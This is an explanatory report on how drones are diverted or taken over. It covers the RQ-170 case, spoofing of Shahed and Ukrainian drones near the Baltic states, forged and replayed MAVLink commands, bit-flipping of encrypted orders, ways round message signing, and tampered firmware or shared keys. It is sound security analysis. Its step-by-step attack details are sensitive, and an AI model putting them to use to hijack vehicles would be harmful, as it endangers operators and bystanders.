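The Defense Department said it had lost control of a drone on a mission over western Afghanistan and was investigating the cause. A senior official, speaking anonymously, said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American, and his administration asked for it back. Both sides therefore agree that the Americans lost control of the drone and that Iran ended up with it, but they disagree about how this happened. Neither has published records that would settle the question.

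American aeronautical engineers doubted the Iranian account because, they said, the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which use no outside signal that an attacker could fake. The encryption of the military GPS signal was another obstacle. Switching to the civil signal under jamming, as described in the previous section, would remove the encryption obstacle, but the drone could still navigate by its inertial sensors. False satellite readings could still have drawn it off course if it used satellite readings to correct those sensors. Whether it did so, and how much weight it gave the readings, is not public.

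Also, none of the outdoor tests in the previous section landed a drone at a chosen spot. This would be somewhat less difficult in the engineer's version, because the drone's own landing routine does the fine steering. But the spoofer would still have to track the aircraft, which was designed to be hard to track.

The condition of the aircraft doesn't settle whether Iran controlled it in flight. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, argued that such an intact airframe ruled out an engine or navigation failure and left either an electronic attack or a fault in the command system. Some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and Iran had reassembled it for display. In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory. If genuine, the video shows that Iranian specialists could read stored data after the capture, but like the recordings in Iraq, it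 doesn't prove control in flight.

### Russian Shahed-type drones over Ukraine

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia also manufactures. It flies to coordinates stored before launch, using satellite navigation and inertial sensors. Ukraine jams and spoofs the satellite signals, mainly to make the drones miss. This interferes with the drone's position data but does not change the stored coordinates.

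Official figures suggest that the method works on a large scale, but they are easy to misread. Ukraine's air force reported that Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25–26 November 2024. It said it shot down 76 and lost track of more than 90 others, probably because of electronic warfare, while five more flew towards Belarus.

A drone counts as lost when it disappears from radar without being shot down. Spoofing may have sent it into a field, or jamming may have left it to drift until its fuel ran out. But its engine may also have failed, or it may have dropped too low for the radar. Russia also sends cheap decoys, some of them unarmed, that would have come down harmlessly anyway. The figure is therefore at best a rough upper limit on losses to electronic warfare, and it does not count spoofing separately. In later reports the air force often combined drones "shot down or suppressed"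 into one total, so readers cannot work out even that limit. Outsiders cannot check the nightly count, though they can examine individual wrecks.

Five drones headed for Belarus, although Ukraine had no obvious reason to send Russian explosives there. A defender who only wants drones to miss a city may push some of them over a border without choosing where they land.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states, 2026

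In 2026 Ukraine was sending explosive drones to attack Russia's Baltic ports. These ports handle nearly 40% of Russian oil and gas exports, according to *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. From March, some of the drones strayed into Finland and the three Baltic states, where most did no damage.

In the most serious incident, on 7 May, two drones crossed from Russia into Latvia and hit an oil depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border, damaging four empty tanks. Latvian police confirmed the number of drones (Dovhaniuk, *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*). Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic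 fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses such a tactic.

Ukraine's account is much better evidence that the drones were Ukrainian than that Russia diverted them. Ukraine embarrassed itself by admitting that its weapons had hit a friendly country, where the defence minister and then the prime minister lost their posts. But blaming Russia for the diversion suited Kyiv. That claim may well be true, but it comes from one side in the war.

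On 19 May a Romanian fighter on NATO patrol shot down a drone over southern Estonia. The pilot identified it by eye and hit it with the first missile, and it fell in marshland, according to *«Мы сами»: истребитель НАТО впервые сбил украинский беспилотник над Эстонией*, RTVI's Russian-language report of the Estonian press conference. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said the drone had probably been heading for targets in Russia. *Suspected Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia* (Bir, 2026) adds that Pevkur's Ukrainian counterpart apologised by telephone. The shooting-down is not in dispute, and the apology makes Ukrainian ownership very likely. The only evidence for the cause is the opinion of an Estonian parliamentarian, Marko Mihkelson, that Russian interference had "most likely" pushed the drone off course.

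The next day a drone approached Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Members of parliament took shelter underground and the airport closed. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) attributes the alert to Russian interference, but the reported facts fit jamming, spoofing and a navigation fault equally well.

### What Lithuania counted

On 26 May Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) quotes him as calling the interference "systemic, permanent" and gives its range as up to 450 km. The Russian embassy in Vilnius did not immediately reply, but Moscow has often denied such accusations and called them a Western smear.

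Livingstone writes that Lithuania said Russia was using spoofing to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. In the Reuters interview, Kuliesius said that interference with mobile-phone networks near Kaliningrad rose sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks, but he did not claim that Russia was steering the drones. The same rise would also be expected if Russia were only defending its ports. Asta Skaisgiryte, foreign policy adviser to Lithuania's president, told Reuters that deliberate redirection was possible.

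The range also needs care. Reuters says Kuliesius did not explain how anyone had measured it, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja zwiększyła możliwości spoofingu GPS. Zakłócenia mogą uderzyć w Polskę* reports that the regulator worked it out from disruptions in ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their own position. Aircraft fly high, and these radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their reach. A common approximation is:

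range in km ≈ 4.1 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height), with both heights in metres

For a 30 m mast, that gives:

| Receiver | Height | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 11,000 m | 450 km |
| Drone | 3,000 m | 250 km |
| Drone | 300 m | 90 km |

The first row closely matches the Lithuanian figure. But Rēzekne is more than 300 km from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, and the drones that hit the depot came from the Russian side, which is even further away. If these heights are realistic, ground transmitters in Kaliningrad probably did not divert the drones, though transmitters elsewhere in Russia could have. If the count is right, the growth from three antennas to 36 is good evidence that Russia has invested heavily in spoofing, but it is weak evidence of what happened to the drones at Rēzekne.

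Jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad are a more plausible cause for drones that pass closer to it. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported on 4 November that this interference was still affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

### Steered, pushed away or lost?

A drone aimed at a Russian port can end up in Estonia without anyone sending it there. On 25 March one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) notes that some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory and that flights of that length magnify small errors. A drone that flies 1,000 km with a heading error of 3° misses its target by about 52 km. Jamming alone could cause such a miss by leaving the drone with only its inertial sensors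 to navigate by.

The planned route matters too. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. If so, a much smaller error would take them across the border. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said Kyiv chose routes to minimize the risk to its allies.

Russia may also send false positions to push drones away from a port, without caring where they come down. This is deliberate diversion, but the outsider influences the drone's course only by keeping it from its target. Steering it to a particular place would require the tracking and constant adjustment that the White Sands team found so difficult.

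Heorhii Tykhyi, the spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, told Reuters that Ukraine had intelligence that Russia was deliberately redirecting its drones, though the report gives no details of that intelligence. Jaak Tarien, a former commander of the Estonian air force, was sceptical. In ERR News' *Former Air Force chief*, he guessed that Russia misled fewer than 10% of the drones Ukraine sent. He thought the drones probably navigated by terrain and inertial sensors, and that interference led some of them astray when they updated their position by GPS. He believed they then wandered without Russian control, but said this was a theory.

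The two drones at Rēzekne look like the best physical evidence for precise steering, since lost drones should scatter. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, offered another explanation. He said that long-range drones carry simple artificial intelligence that looks for pre-programmed targets, according to UNIAN's *Українські дрони могли помилково атакувати нафтобазу в Латвії через ШІ*, which relays the Latvian broadcaster LSM. Latvian oil tanks resemble Russian ones, so two drones lost in the same region could each have picked out the same depot.

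Nobody has proved this. If it is correct, false or missing position data brought the drones to Latvia, where their recognition software, working as designed, selected the tanks as targets. The goal of destroying an oil tank never changed. A check that the drone was over Russia might have prevented the strike, but only if the check did not rely on the same faulty position data.

Russian officials instead accuse the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace. On 19 May Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone personnel were already at Latvian bases, which Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* describes as unsubstantiated. All three Baltic governments deny it. If Russia's account is right, the drones over the Baltic states were on their planned route and nobody had tampered with them. That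 is hard to reconcile with the fact that two of them exploded at an empty Latvian oil depot.

### What the investigations found

A Ukrainian military source told Reuters in May that a "serious" investigation was under way into how Russia was causing the drones to veer off course. Between June and November, authorities in the Baltic states published findings that mostly cover where drones came from and how well the armed forces responded, with much less on what happened inside the drones.

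In June, Estonia found a crashed drone carrying five kilograms of explosives, which had probably come down on 3 June during a Ukrainian attack on Russia, according to HN24's *V Estónsku našli havarovaný dron s piatimi kilogramami výbušnín* (2026). An unexploded drone may be much more useful to investigators than one that has exploded, because its memory may still hold the positions its receiver calculated.

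By July, Latvia's armed forces had completed an internal inquiry into the military's response to the Rēzekne incident. ČT24's *V lotyšských ozbrojených silách za incident s dronem nebude nikdo potrestán* (2026) reported that the inquiry found shortcomings but led to no disciplinary action. The final report is secret. Latvian police had separately passed a criminal case to the State Security Service.

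In August the Latvian military reported on another drone, which an Italian fighter had shot down on the 14th. The drone was Ukrainian and had entered from Belarus, and the military considered a link to Russian electronic warfare very likely, according to Lrytas' *Latvija* (2026). This is the clearest official finding of the period, but the military did not call the link certain or claim that Russia chose the drone's destination.

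In March, the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service confirmed that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. But in October, prosecutors closed the case because they could not establish where the drone came from or exactly what had happened. The explosion had left too little wreckage, and neither Ukrainian experts nor a technical examination could provide the missing information. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) adds that the security service saw no sign of deliberate action against Estonia. This weakens any claim that somebody aimed the drone at the power station, but does not rule it out, because so little wreckage remained.

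Identifiable parts can show who built a drone but may not show who launched it. In August Lithuania's defence minister warned that Russia could use recovered pieces of Ukrainian drones to stage an attack on Baltic infrastructure, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026).

On the night before 11 November, at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on north-western Russia, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

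According to the May Reuters report, some of the earlier strays flew back out of Baltic airspace. If a drone left because it had regained its true position and turned towards its Russian target, its goal was still intact after the interference stopped. But a lost drone flying straight would also leave eventually. Distinguishing the two cases would require the drone's flight records.

### Has an enemy ever used a captured drone's weapon?

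The Predators over Iraq could carry missiles, but the militants only watched their video. The RQ-170 was a reconnaissance aircraft. The Shahed-type drones and the Ukrainian strays did carry explosives. These cases are less simple, because anyone who steers a one-way attack drone onto a chosen building has used its weapon without sending it an order.

Rēzekne would be such a case if Russia had chosen the depot as the target. No public evidence shows that it did, and Kairišs's explanation doesn't depend on it. Even then, Russia would have redirected the drones by falsifying position data, not by giving them new orders.

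The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. An armed force that lost command of a missile-carrying drone would have good reason to classify the incident, and an enemy who had found a way in might keep it secret for later use. At least some of the silence also has a simpler explanation, which is that a defender usually only needs to make a drone miss, and can do that with radio noise, false position signals or missiles, without forging an order.

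## Can an intruder send a drone new orders over its command link?

An intruder can send a drone new orders if the drone does not check who sent them. Researchers have done this to a hobby autopilot, a police drone and a cheap consumer model. The remedy is to authenticate orders. Much of the widely used software for small drones can now do this, but only after the owner has set a key.

### Why a drone takes orders in the air

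Autopilots let a ground station replace a drone's stored waypoints during a flight, because the operator may need to change the plan. A search team may learn that somebody saw the missing walker in another valley, a rescue helicopter may need the airspace, or a headwind may drain the battery faster than expected. Konapalli and colleagues say these updates are one reason drones are so widely used, and add that the same flexibility gives an attacker more to target.

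Uploading a new mission plan replaces a drone's goal more directly than any other form of tampering. The intruder may need to transmit only briefly, whereas someone who falsifies navigation signals has to keep transmitting. The drone then uses true navigation data to steer itself to the new destination, and continues after the intruder stops transmitting.

Most owners need a drone that obeys them in flight, so it has to distinguish their orders from an intruder's. A maker could block an intruder's orders by building a drone that ignores all orders after take-off. A one-way attack drone that only flies to coordinates stored before launch comes close to this. But nobody could recall such a drone, and a delivery company could not stop one that was heading towards a helicopter.

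### What the messages can do

PX4, ArduPilot and many ground stations use MAVLink, an open message format that carries orders to the drone and reports from it. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, an attacker within range of an unprotected link can overwrite the mission, change any flight setting, delete files, stop the motors or crash the drone. These are all ordinary functions that ground stations use. Konapalli and colleagues add that an attacker can change the home position and imitate the pilot's control-stick movements.

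The effects last for very different lengths of time:

| Forged message | What it changes | After the intruder stops transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| New mission plan | The stored waypoints | The drone flies the new plan |
| Imitated stick movements | The pilot's latest request | The effect ends when the pilot's own commands replace it |
| New home position | The destination of a later return | Nothing shows until the drone flies "home" |
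| Changed flight setting | How the software behaves | The change stays until somebody resets it |
| False battery report | The drone's data about itself | An emergency landing may already be under way |

The last row lists false data rather than an order. The data arrives over the same link, but it can only trigger a fail-safe.

Version 1 of MAVLink gave a drone no way to check who had sent a message. Each message carried a sender number and a checksum, a short value calculated from the rest of the message. Anyone could use any sender's number. The checksum caught errors caused by radio noise, but calculating it required no secret, so a forger could produce a correct one as easily as the drone's owner could.

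### Signing a message

Version 2 lets the sender add 13 bytes to a message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides them into a one-byte number for the link, a six-byte timestamp and a six-byte signature. The drone and the ground station both store the same secret key, which is 32 bytes long. The sender calculates:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256 (key + message + link number + timestamp)

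SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any amount of data into 256 bits that look random. Changing one bit of the input changes the result unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the key. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result differs from the signature. An intruder who alters the destination in a genuine order would need a new signature and can't calculate one without the key.

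Forty-eight bits is short for this purpose, so it is worth working out how long a forger would need to guess a signature. The number of possible signatures is

2⁴⁸ = 281,474,976,710,656

and at 1,000 tries a second,

281,474,976,710,656 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 281 billion seconds ≈ 8,900 years.

That is the average time to success if every try is an independent guess. A forger who could keep sending the same message with a different signature each time would need half as long on average. If the drone is overhead for 30 minutes, the forger can make 1.8 million tries, with about a 1 in 156 million chance of success. Even at a million tries a second, independent guesses would take about nine years on average.

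These odds assume that the forger has to test every guess on the drone. But an eavesdropper who has recorded one signed message can test possible keys against it on a home computer. A random 32-byte key is safe from this attack because nobody could search all the possible keys. However, the MAVLink documentation also allows an owner to make the key by typing a phrase and running it through SHA-256, and somebody may guess an obvious phrase, such as the name of the police force.

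### Playing back an old order

An intruder could also record a genuine order and transmit it again later. The signature would be correct, because the owner's ground station produced it. The timestamp, which counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015, is meant to prevent this kind of replay.

Suppose the owner orders a drone to fly to B at 14:00 and an intruder records the message. At 14:10 the owner orders the drone home, and at 14:11 the intruder transmits the recording. The drone has already received a message from that sender stamped 14:10, so it discards the one stamped 14:00. The intruder cannot change the stamp to 14:11, because the timestamp is part of the signed data and the signature would no longer match. A drone should also reject any signed message stamped more than a minute behind its own clock.

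A restart can weaken these rules, since the drone may lose its record of the messages it has received and may no longer have the correct time. MAVLink's documentation therefore tells developers to save the time regularly, ideally once a minute. When the drone starts up, it should use the saved time or the time on its clock, whichever is later. It should apply the same rule when it gets the time from satellite navigation, so that a false signal cannot turn its clock back.

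PX4 saves the time during a proper shutdown, but in practice most people just pull out the battery. The saved time then usually dates from the day the owner last set the key, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. If nothing else has corrected the clock, a drone that has just started might accept an order recorded last week as new. The opportunity is probably brief, because under MAVLink's rules the owner's first signed message would move the clock forward past the recorded order. For this reason, the *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends keeping the timestamps across restarts.

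### Why encryption does not do the same job

Anyone with a receiver can still read signed MAVLink messages. Encryption would hide their contents, but encryption alone can let an intruder change an order without being able to read it.

Many ciphers work by combining the message with a stream of secret bits. Wherever the secret bit is 1, the cipher flips the message bit, and the receiver flips it back. Here is an order to fly at 50 m:

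| Step | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order before encryption | 00110010 | 50 m |
| Secret bits | 10110100 | |
| Encrypted order | 10000110 | Unreadable |
| Encrypted order with its second bit flipped | 11000110 | Unreadable |
| What the drone decrypts | 01110010 | 114 m |

The intruder has raised the drone by 64 m without knowing the key or the original height. The intruder only needed to know where the altitude is in the message. An ordinary checksum is not a reliable defence, because the intruder can often alter it in the same way. Other ciphers do not allow such precise changes, but an intruder can still replay an encrypted order if nothing in it shows that it is old.

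Authenticated encryption hides a message's contents and detects changes to them. The radio or the network can apply it to everything on the link. PX4's documentation recommends this over signing where it is available.

### What happened when researchers tried

In his master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Vulnerability Analysis of the MAVLink Protocol for Command and Control*, Marty (2014) tested attacks on unprotected MAVLink. He set up an ArduPilot autopilot, detached from its aircraft, about 6 m from a ground station and an attacker's computer. The attacker listened to the link, injected orders, or sent a loiter order every second so that the owner could not use the drone. Each attack succeeded in all five runs. Marty also demonstrated the attacks in the field with a model aeroplane that had a 2.4 m wingspan and carried two foam footballs as mock bombs.

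Five runs are convincing here, despite the small sample, because the autopilot had no check that could have rejected the orders. Reaching the link was harder, and Marty assumed the attacker already knew its radio settings. He calculated that searching the likely combinations within five minutes would take more than 6,000 small computers, and thought bribing an operator might cost less. His results therefore show what an intruder can do once on the link, but give little indication of how often one would get there.

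The attacks disrupted the drone's messages to the ground station, which lost about 0.2% of them in normal operation, 14% while the attacker was injecting orders and 20% while the attacker was blocking the owner. Marty suspected the radios were competing for the same time slots. An alert operator might notice the poor connection, but flying behind a hill could cause similar losses.

Marty had hoped to measure how much power cryptography would use and how much delay it would add. He could not get encrypted messages to pass between the autopilot and the ground station, so he tested no defences. He also warned against generalising from his results.

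In 2016 Nils Rodday reported on a much more expensive drone, of a kind that police forces used. He had studied it at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, and the manufacturer lent it to him on condition that he did not name the company. The operator's tablet sent orders to a radio unit over Wi-Fi with outdated encryption, and the unit relayed them to the drone with no encryption. Rodday got between the operator and the drone and sent his own orders. The radio chip could have encrypted the traffic, but the manufacturer had left that function off to avoid delaying the pilot's commands. The demonstration covered only one model, so it does not show how common the fault was among police drones, but it does show that a high price did not guarantee a protected link.

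Pratama, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Behind The Wings*, found a similar weakness in a DJI Mini SE with the latest software then available. The drone encrypted its link with a method that experts had long considered insecure, and it used the same key from one flight to the next. The method also had no protection against replayed messages. The researchers recovered the key by listening to the link, then watched the drone manoeuvre to work out which messages went with which movements. They forged messages for all ten control states they had identified, from starting the propellers to flying left, and the drone responded to every one.

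The intruder did not need to turn off the owner's controller, because the drone accepted commands from both controllers at once. An owner who noticed something wrong and pushed the stick the other way would have been competing with the intruder. The intruder sent only momentary stick commands, which left no new destination in the drone's memory.

The paper reports success for each command but not the number of attempts or the attack's maximum range. Its result covers only the Wi-Fi link on one inexpensive model. More advanced DJI drones use a different link, which Pratama and colleagues discussed but did not attack.

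### Can genuine commands mislead the autopilot?

Konapalli and colleagues traced commands through ArduPilot's code to the motors and concluded that an intruder can mislead the autopilot with legitimate commands alone, without exploiting a fault in its software. The obvious example is an order to fly to a new destination, which the software carries out as its designers intended.

In less obvious cases, the intruder changes the drone's settings. ArduPilot lets a ground station adjust how strongly each controller reacts to an error. If the intruder sets the reaction far too high, the drone may overshoot, correct too hard and overshoot again until it becomes unstable. If the intruder slows the main control loop too much, corrections arrive late. In both cases the drone may keep the same destination, but it can no longer fly there safely.

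The argument is a sound reading of the code but much weaker evidence of how often an attack would work. The paper mentions checks in a simulator and on hardware but gives no success rates, and leaves a systematic evaluation to future work. The commands are "legitimate" in form, but an outsider has no right to send them, and signing would stop that outsider.

Signing would not stop somebody who has the key. The paper's approach is more useful against such a person, because an autopilot could refuse a dangerous setting whoever sent it, or refuse to change certain settings in flight. PX4 already does this in one case, rejecting any change to the signing key while the motors are armed, even if the request carries a valid signature.

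### Ways round the signature

The most common gap is that nobody has turned signing on. A PX4 drone with no stored key sends unsigned messages and accepts everything it receives. It also has no way to check a request to set its first key, so anyone who can reach an unprotected link can set that key and lock the owner out. PX4 advises owners to set the key over a trusted connection, such as a USB cable, before they use the drone on an open link. ArduPilot's ground software sends the key to the vehicle unencrypted, according to ArduPilot's *Packet Signing*, so anyone eavesdropping on the radio link at that moment would get it.

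Sharing the key creates a different weakness, because any device that holds it can sign a message in the name of any other. These devices include the ground station, the autopilot, an extra onboard computer and perhaps the camera. According to PX4's documentation, a valid signature shows that the sender has the key, but not which device it is. An intruder could therefore use a cheap, poorly secured camera to send the autopilot a new mission. An intruder with a stolen key or control of the ground station can also produce valid signatures.

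ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* exempts USB connections from the signature check so that an owner who has lost the key can plug in a cable and remove the key from the drone. This is reasonable if only trusted people can touch the drone, but less so if it is left unattended. PX4 now applies signing to USB as well, but it stores the key on a removable memory card, and anyone who takes out the card can read the key or disable signing.

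PX4 also accepts a few kinds of unsigned message even when signing is on, because some equipment cannot sign. These include the heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is present and working, and reports on the state of the radio link. Warnings about nearby aircraft may also arrive unsigned, but only on a connection the owner has set aside for a traffic receiver. Without that restriction, an intruder on any link could report a nonexistent aircraft and make the drone avoid it. OWASP advises treating a heartbeat only as a sign that a component is present, never as permission to give orders.

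### What has been fixed

PX4 was slow to adopt message signing. John pointed out on the project's user forum, in *Message Signing In PX4*, that a proposal to add it had been waiting since 2021. PX4 now includes signing as standard, so owners don't need to install a special version. Specialists audited the signing protocol when it was drafted, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation.

In March 2026, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) that somebody with access to PX4's MAVLink interface could run any system command without cryptographic authentication. The advisory lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as affected sectors. The official vulnerability record, ICS-CERT's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), lists only a simulator build of version 1.16.0. Newer versions may also be exposed,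 because PX4's documentation for version 1.17 still describes MAVLink messages as unauthenticated by default and leaves it to whoever builds or configures the drone to protect the link.

Pratama and colleagues reported the Mini SE flaw to DJI on 2 June 2023 and sent a working demonstration ten days later. DJI replied that it already knew about the vulnerability, but gave no date for a fix and stopped answering questions about one. The researchers then published their code. They noted that the drone's Wi-Fi chip supported stronger encryption, so a software update alone might have made the attack much harder.

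### Military links

Armed forces publish little about how they protect their command links, but the general approach for large military drones is public. These drones use dedicated equipment that encrypts and authenticates traffic, with keys that the armed forces control and replace. Directional antennas make the signal harder to intercept, and radios that keep changing frequency make it harder to jam. These measures don't guarantee that a particular drone is secure. The unencrypted Predator video in Iraq shows that one part of a military link can lack protection that another part has.

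"Military drone" is also a broad term. Pratama and colleagues point out that soldiers in Ukraine fly consumer drones with grenades attached. These drones still have the manufacturer's link unless somebody has replaced it. The PX4 advisory mentions the defence industry, which is another reason not to assume that a drone used for military purposes has a military link.

### Taking over a drone in order to stop it

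Marty called security a "double-edged sword", because the weakness that exposes a friendly drone to attack also lets a defender stop a hostile one. Some counter-drone equipment exploits such weaknesses by detecting a drone's radio link, identifying the model, and then imitating the owner's controller. The Israeli company D-Fend Solutions sells EnforceAir, a system that takes control of drones and lands them where the defender chooses.

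A defender who takes over a drone sends the same forged order that a criminal might, and it overwrites the drone's goal in the same way. Jamming can disrupt other people's radios and may leave the drone hovering over the crowd, whereas a successful takeover lets the defender choose where it comes down. But the Mini SE test suggests that imitating the controller may not be enough if the drone still accepts its owner's commands, so the defender may also have to shut the owner out.

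A takeover system needs the drone's message format, so the system's maker has to analyse each popular model and may have to start again after a software update. A home-made drone with an unusual radio may not be in the system's library. Proper authentication is a harder barrier, because the drone will reject a defender's orders without the key. The police therefore lose a way to take over drones whenever a manufacturer secures a weak command link. Manufacturers could give the police a master key, but thieves would then have a strong reason to steal it.

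Some drones have no radio link to take over. A drone that flies a stored plan with its receiver off cannot receive forged radio orders, and neither can one controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it, as many now are in Ukraine. False satellite signals, like those Noh and colleagues developed for this purpose, may still divert a drone flying a stored plan, but only if it uses satellite navigation. A pilot who steers a fibre-optic drone by its camera may not need satellites. Forged orders work best against an ordinary consumer drone whose owner has taken no precautions. That owner is more likely to be a careless hobbyist near an airport than an attacker who expected resistance.

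## Can tampered software, keys or trained models change a drone's behaviour?

Tampered software can change anything a drone does, and a properly signed command link does not protect against it. If an intruder controls the computer that signs orders, the drone receives a forged order with a valid signature and obeys it.

Suppose an operator tells a police drone to fly to a car park. Just before the ground station signs the message, a malicious program on the station replaces the coordinates with those of a field. The drone accepts the order and flies to the field, although nobody has interfered with the link. The program could also alter the drone's position reports after they arrive, so the operator's map shows the drone over the car park.

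An intruder can get a similar result with a stolen key, or by tampering with the drone itself:

| What the intruder controls | What happens at the signature check | What might expose the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The ground station | The forged order passes | A separate device that shows which orders the drone received |
| A copy of the key | The forged order passes | An order in the drone's log that the ground station never sent |
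| The autopilot's software | The intruder can remove the check | A check on the software before it starts |
| A trained model on board | A genuine order passes, but the model may do something else | A test that happens to include the trigger |

Expensive drones have the same problem. In *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*, Zeniewski writes that military aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 generally have robust encryption and secure links, but can still be vulnerable if somebody compromises their software updates, ground stations or supply chains.

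### The infection at Creech, 2011

American crews fly drones over distant war zones from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. In October 2011 Wired magazine reported that a virus had infected computers in the drone "cockpits" there. The virus recorded keystrokes and had resisted attempts to remove it, according to Baldor's *Computer virus hits military drone program* (2011).

Within a week the Air Force disputed much of this. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) called the program a common type that steals login details, and denied that it recorded keystrokes. Dark Reading reported that an official had told the Associated Press that such programs usually target people who gamble or play games online. The Air Force had found the program on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems. The infected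 computers belonged to a stand-alone support network, separate from the system that pilots use to fly the aircraft.

The two sides also disagreed about how the Air Force's network specialists learned of the malware. The Air Force said they detected it on 15 September and then told the base. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, quoted a source who said the specialists learned of it from the press, after officials at Creech had kept it to themselves for two weeks.

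Neither account describes any effect on a flight, and no public evidence shows that the malware sent a drone an order, altered a mission plan or gave anyone control of an aircraft. The Air Force had an interest in reassuring the public, but Shachtman, who was criticising it, also found no sign that the virus had damaged the drones' systems or sent sensitive information outside the military. He cautioned that a full investigation was only beginning.

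How the malware got in is more worrying than the malware itself. A stand-alone network has no outside connection, but people still have to carry data in and out. General Robert Kehler, who headed US Strategic Command, thought the virus had probably arrived when somebody changed a hard drive by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*. An attacker could deliver a program built to target drones in the same way. The separation between the support network and the flight controls would then matter a great deal, and it would be weaker if crews also carried maps or routes between them.

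### Modified firmware for Russian drones, 2025

Firmware is the software stored in a device that makes its hardware work. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* explains that a drone's firmware carries out the flight-control calculations and the ground station's commands, so someone who changes the firmware can change almost everything the drone does.

A group called Russian Hackers for the Front deliberately changed the software on drones that Russian soldiers wanted modified. Its firmware, named "1001", removes many of the limits that DJI builds into its consumer drones. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that a modified drone can enter no-fly zones, exceed the normal height and distance limits, and fly without GPS to avoid spoofing. It also stops broadcasting the identification signal that some drone detectors rely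 on. The pilot still chooses the drone's destination.

The group did not publish the firmware. It supplied laptops to service centres, more than 400 of them by August 2024, and the laptops apparently received updates from its servers. In July 2025 attackers broke into the servers, displayed a false message on the laptops and shut the system down. The developers told the centres to disconnect their laptops, so the centres could not modify any more drones.

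This is the kind of access an intruder would need to plant a backdoor in thousands of drones at once. The developers said that had not happened. They first called the risk "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, and later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. Their denial is plausible, since an intruder with a working backdoor would have had little reason to reveal the break-in on every screen. But the developers needed soldiers to keep trusting their product, and no independent examination has confirmed their account.

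The possible scale is easier to estimate. The service centres claimed 250,000 modified drones by the end of May 2025, up from a claimed 200,000 in early March, and Shakirov works this out at about 560 a day. If altered firmware had gone out unnoticed for a week, it would have reached

560 × 7 = 3,920 drones.

Outsiders cannot verify the totals, so they are only rough. Shakirov himself considers them plausible, because they would require only one or two drones a day from each centre.

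Later that month, hackers claimed to have attacked Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker. The Record could not verify the claim, and the company called it an attempted attack that had not stopped its work. None of these reports shows that an enemy changed a drone's behaviour in flight.

### Robots that shared a key

Ground robots provide clearer evidence, because independent researchers had physical access to the machines. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

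The robots encrypted the messages that owners use to connect them to Wi-Fi, but every robot's software contained the same key, which Makris had published in July. Anyone who had the key could pass as the owner. The software also failed to check the contents of set-up messages properly, so an intruder could use one to run commands with full control over the system. NIST, the US standards agency, classes the weakness in its vulnerability database as a hard-coded cryptographic key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10.

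The published demonstration only restarted a robot. Makris said an intruder could also hide a program in the start-up routine and prevent the owner from installing new firmware, which would keep the intruder in control after the Bluetooth connection ended. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes this spread more cautiously, as a possibility.

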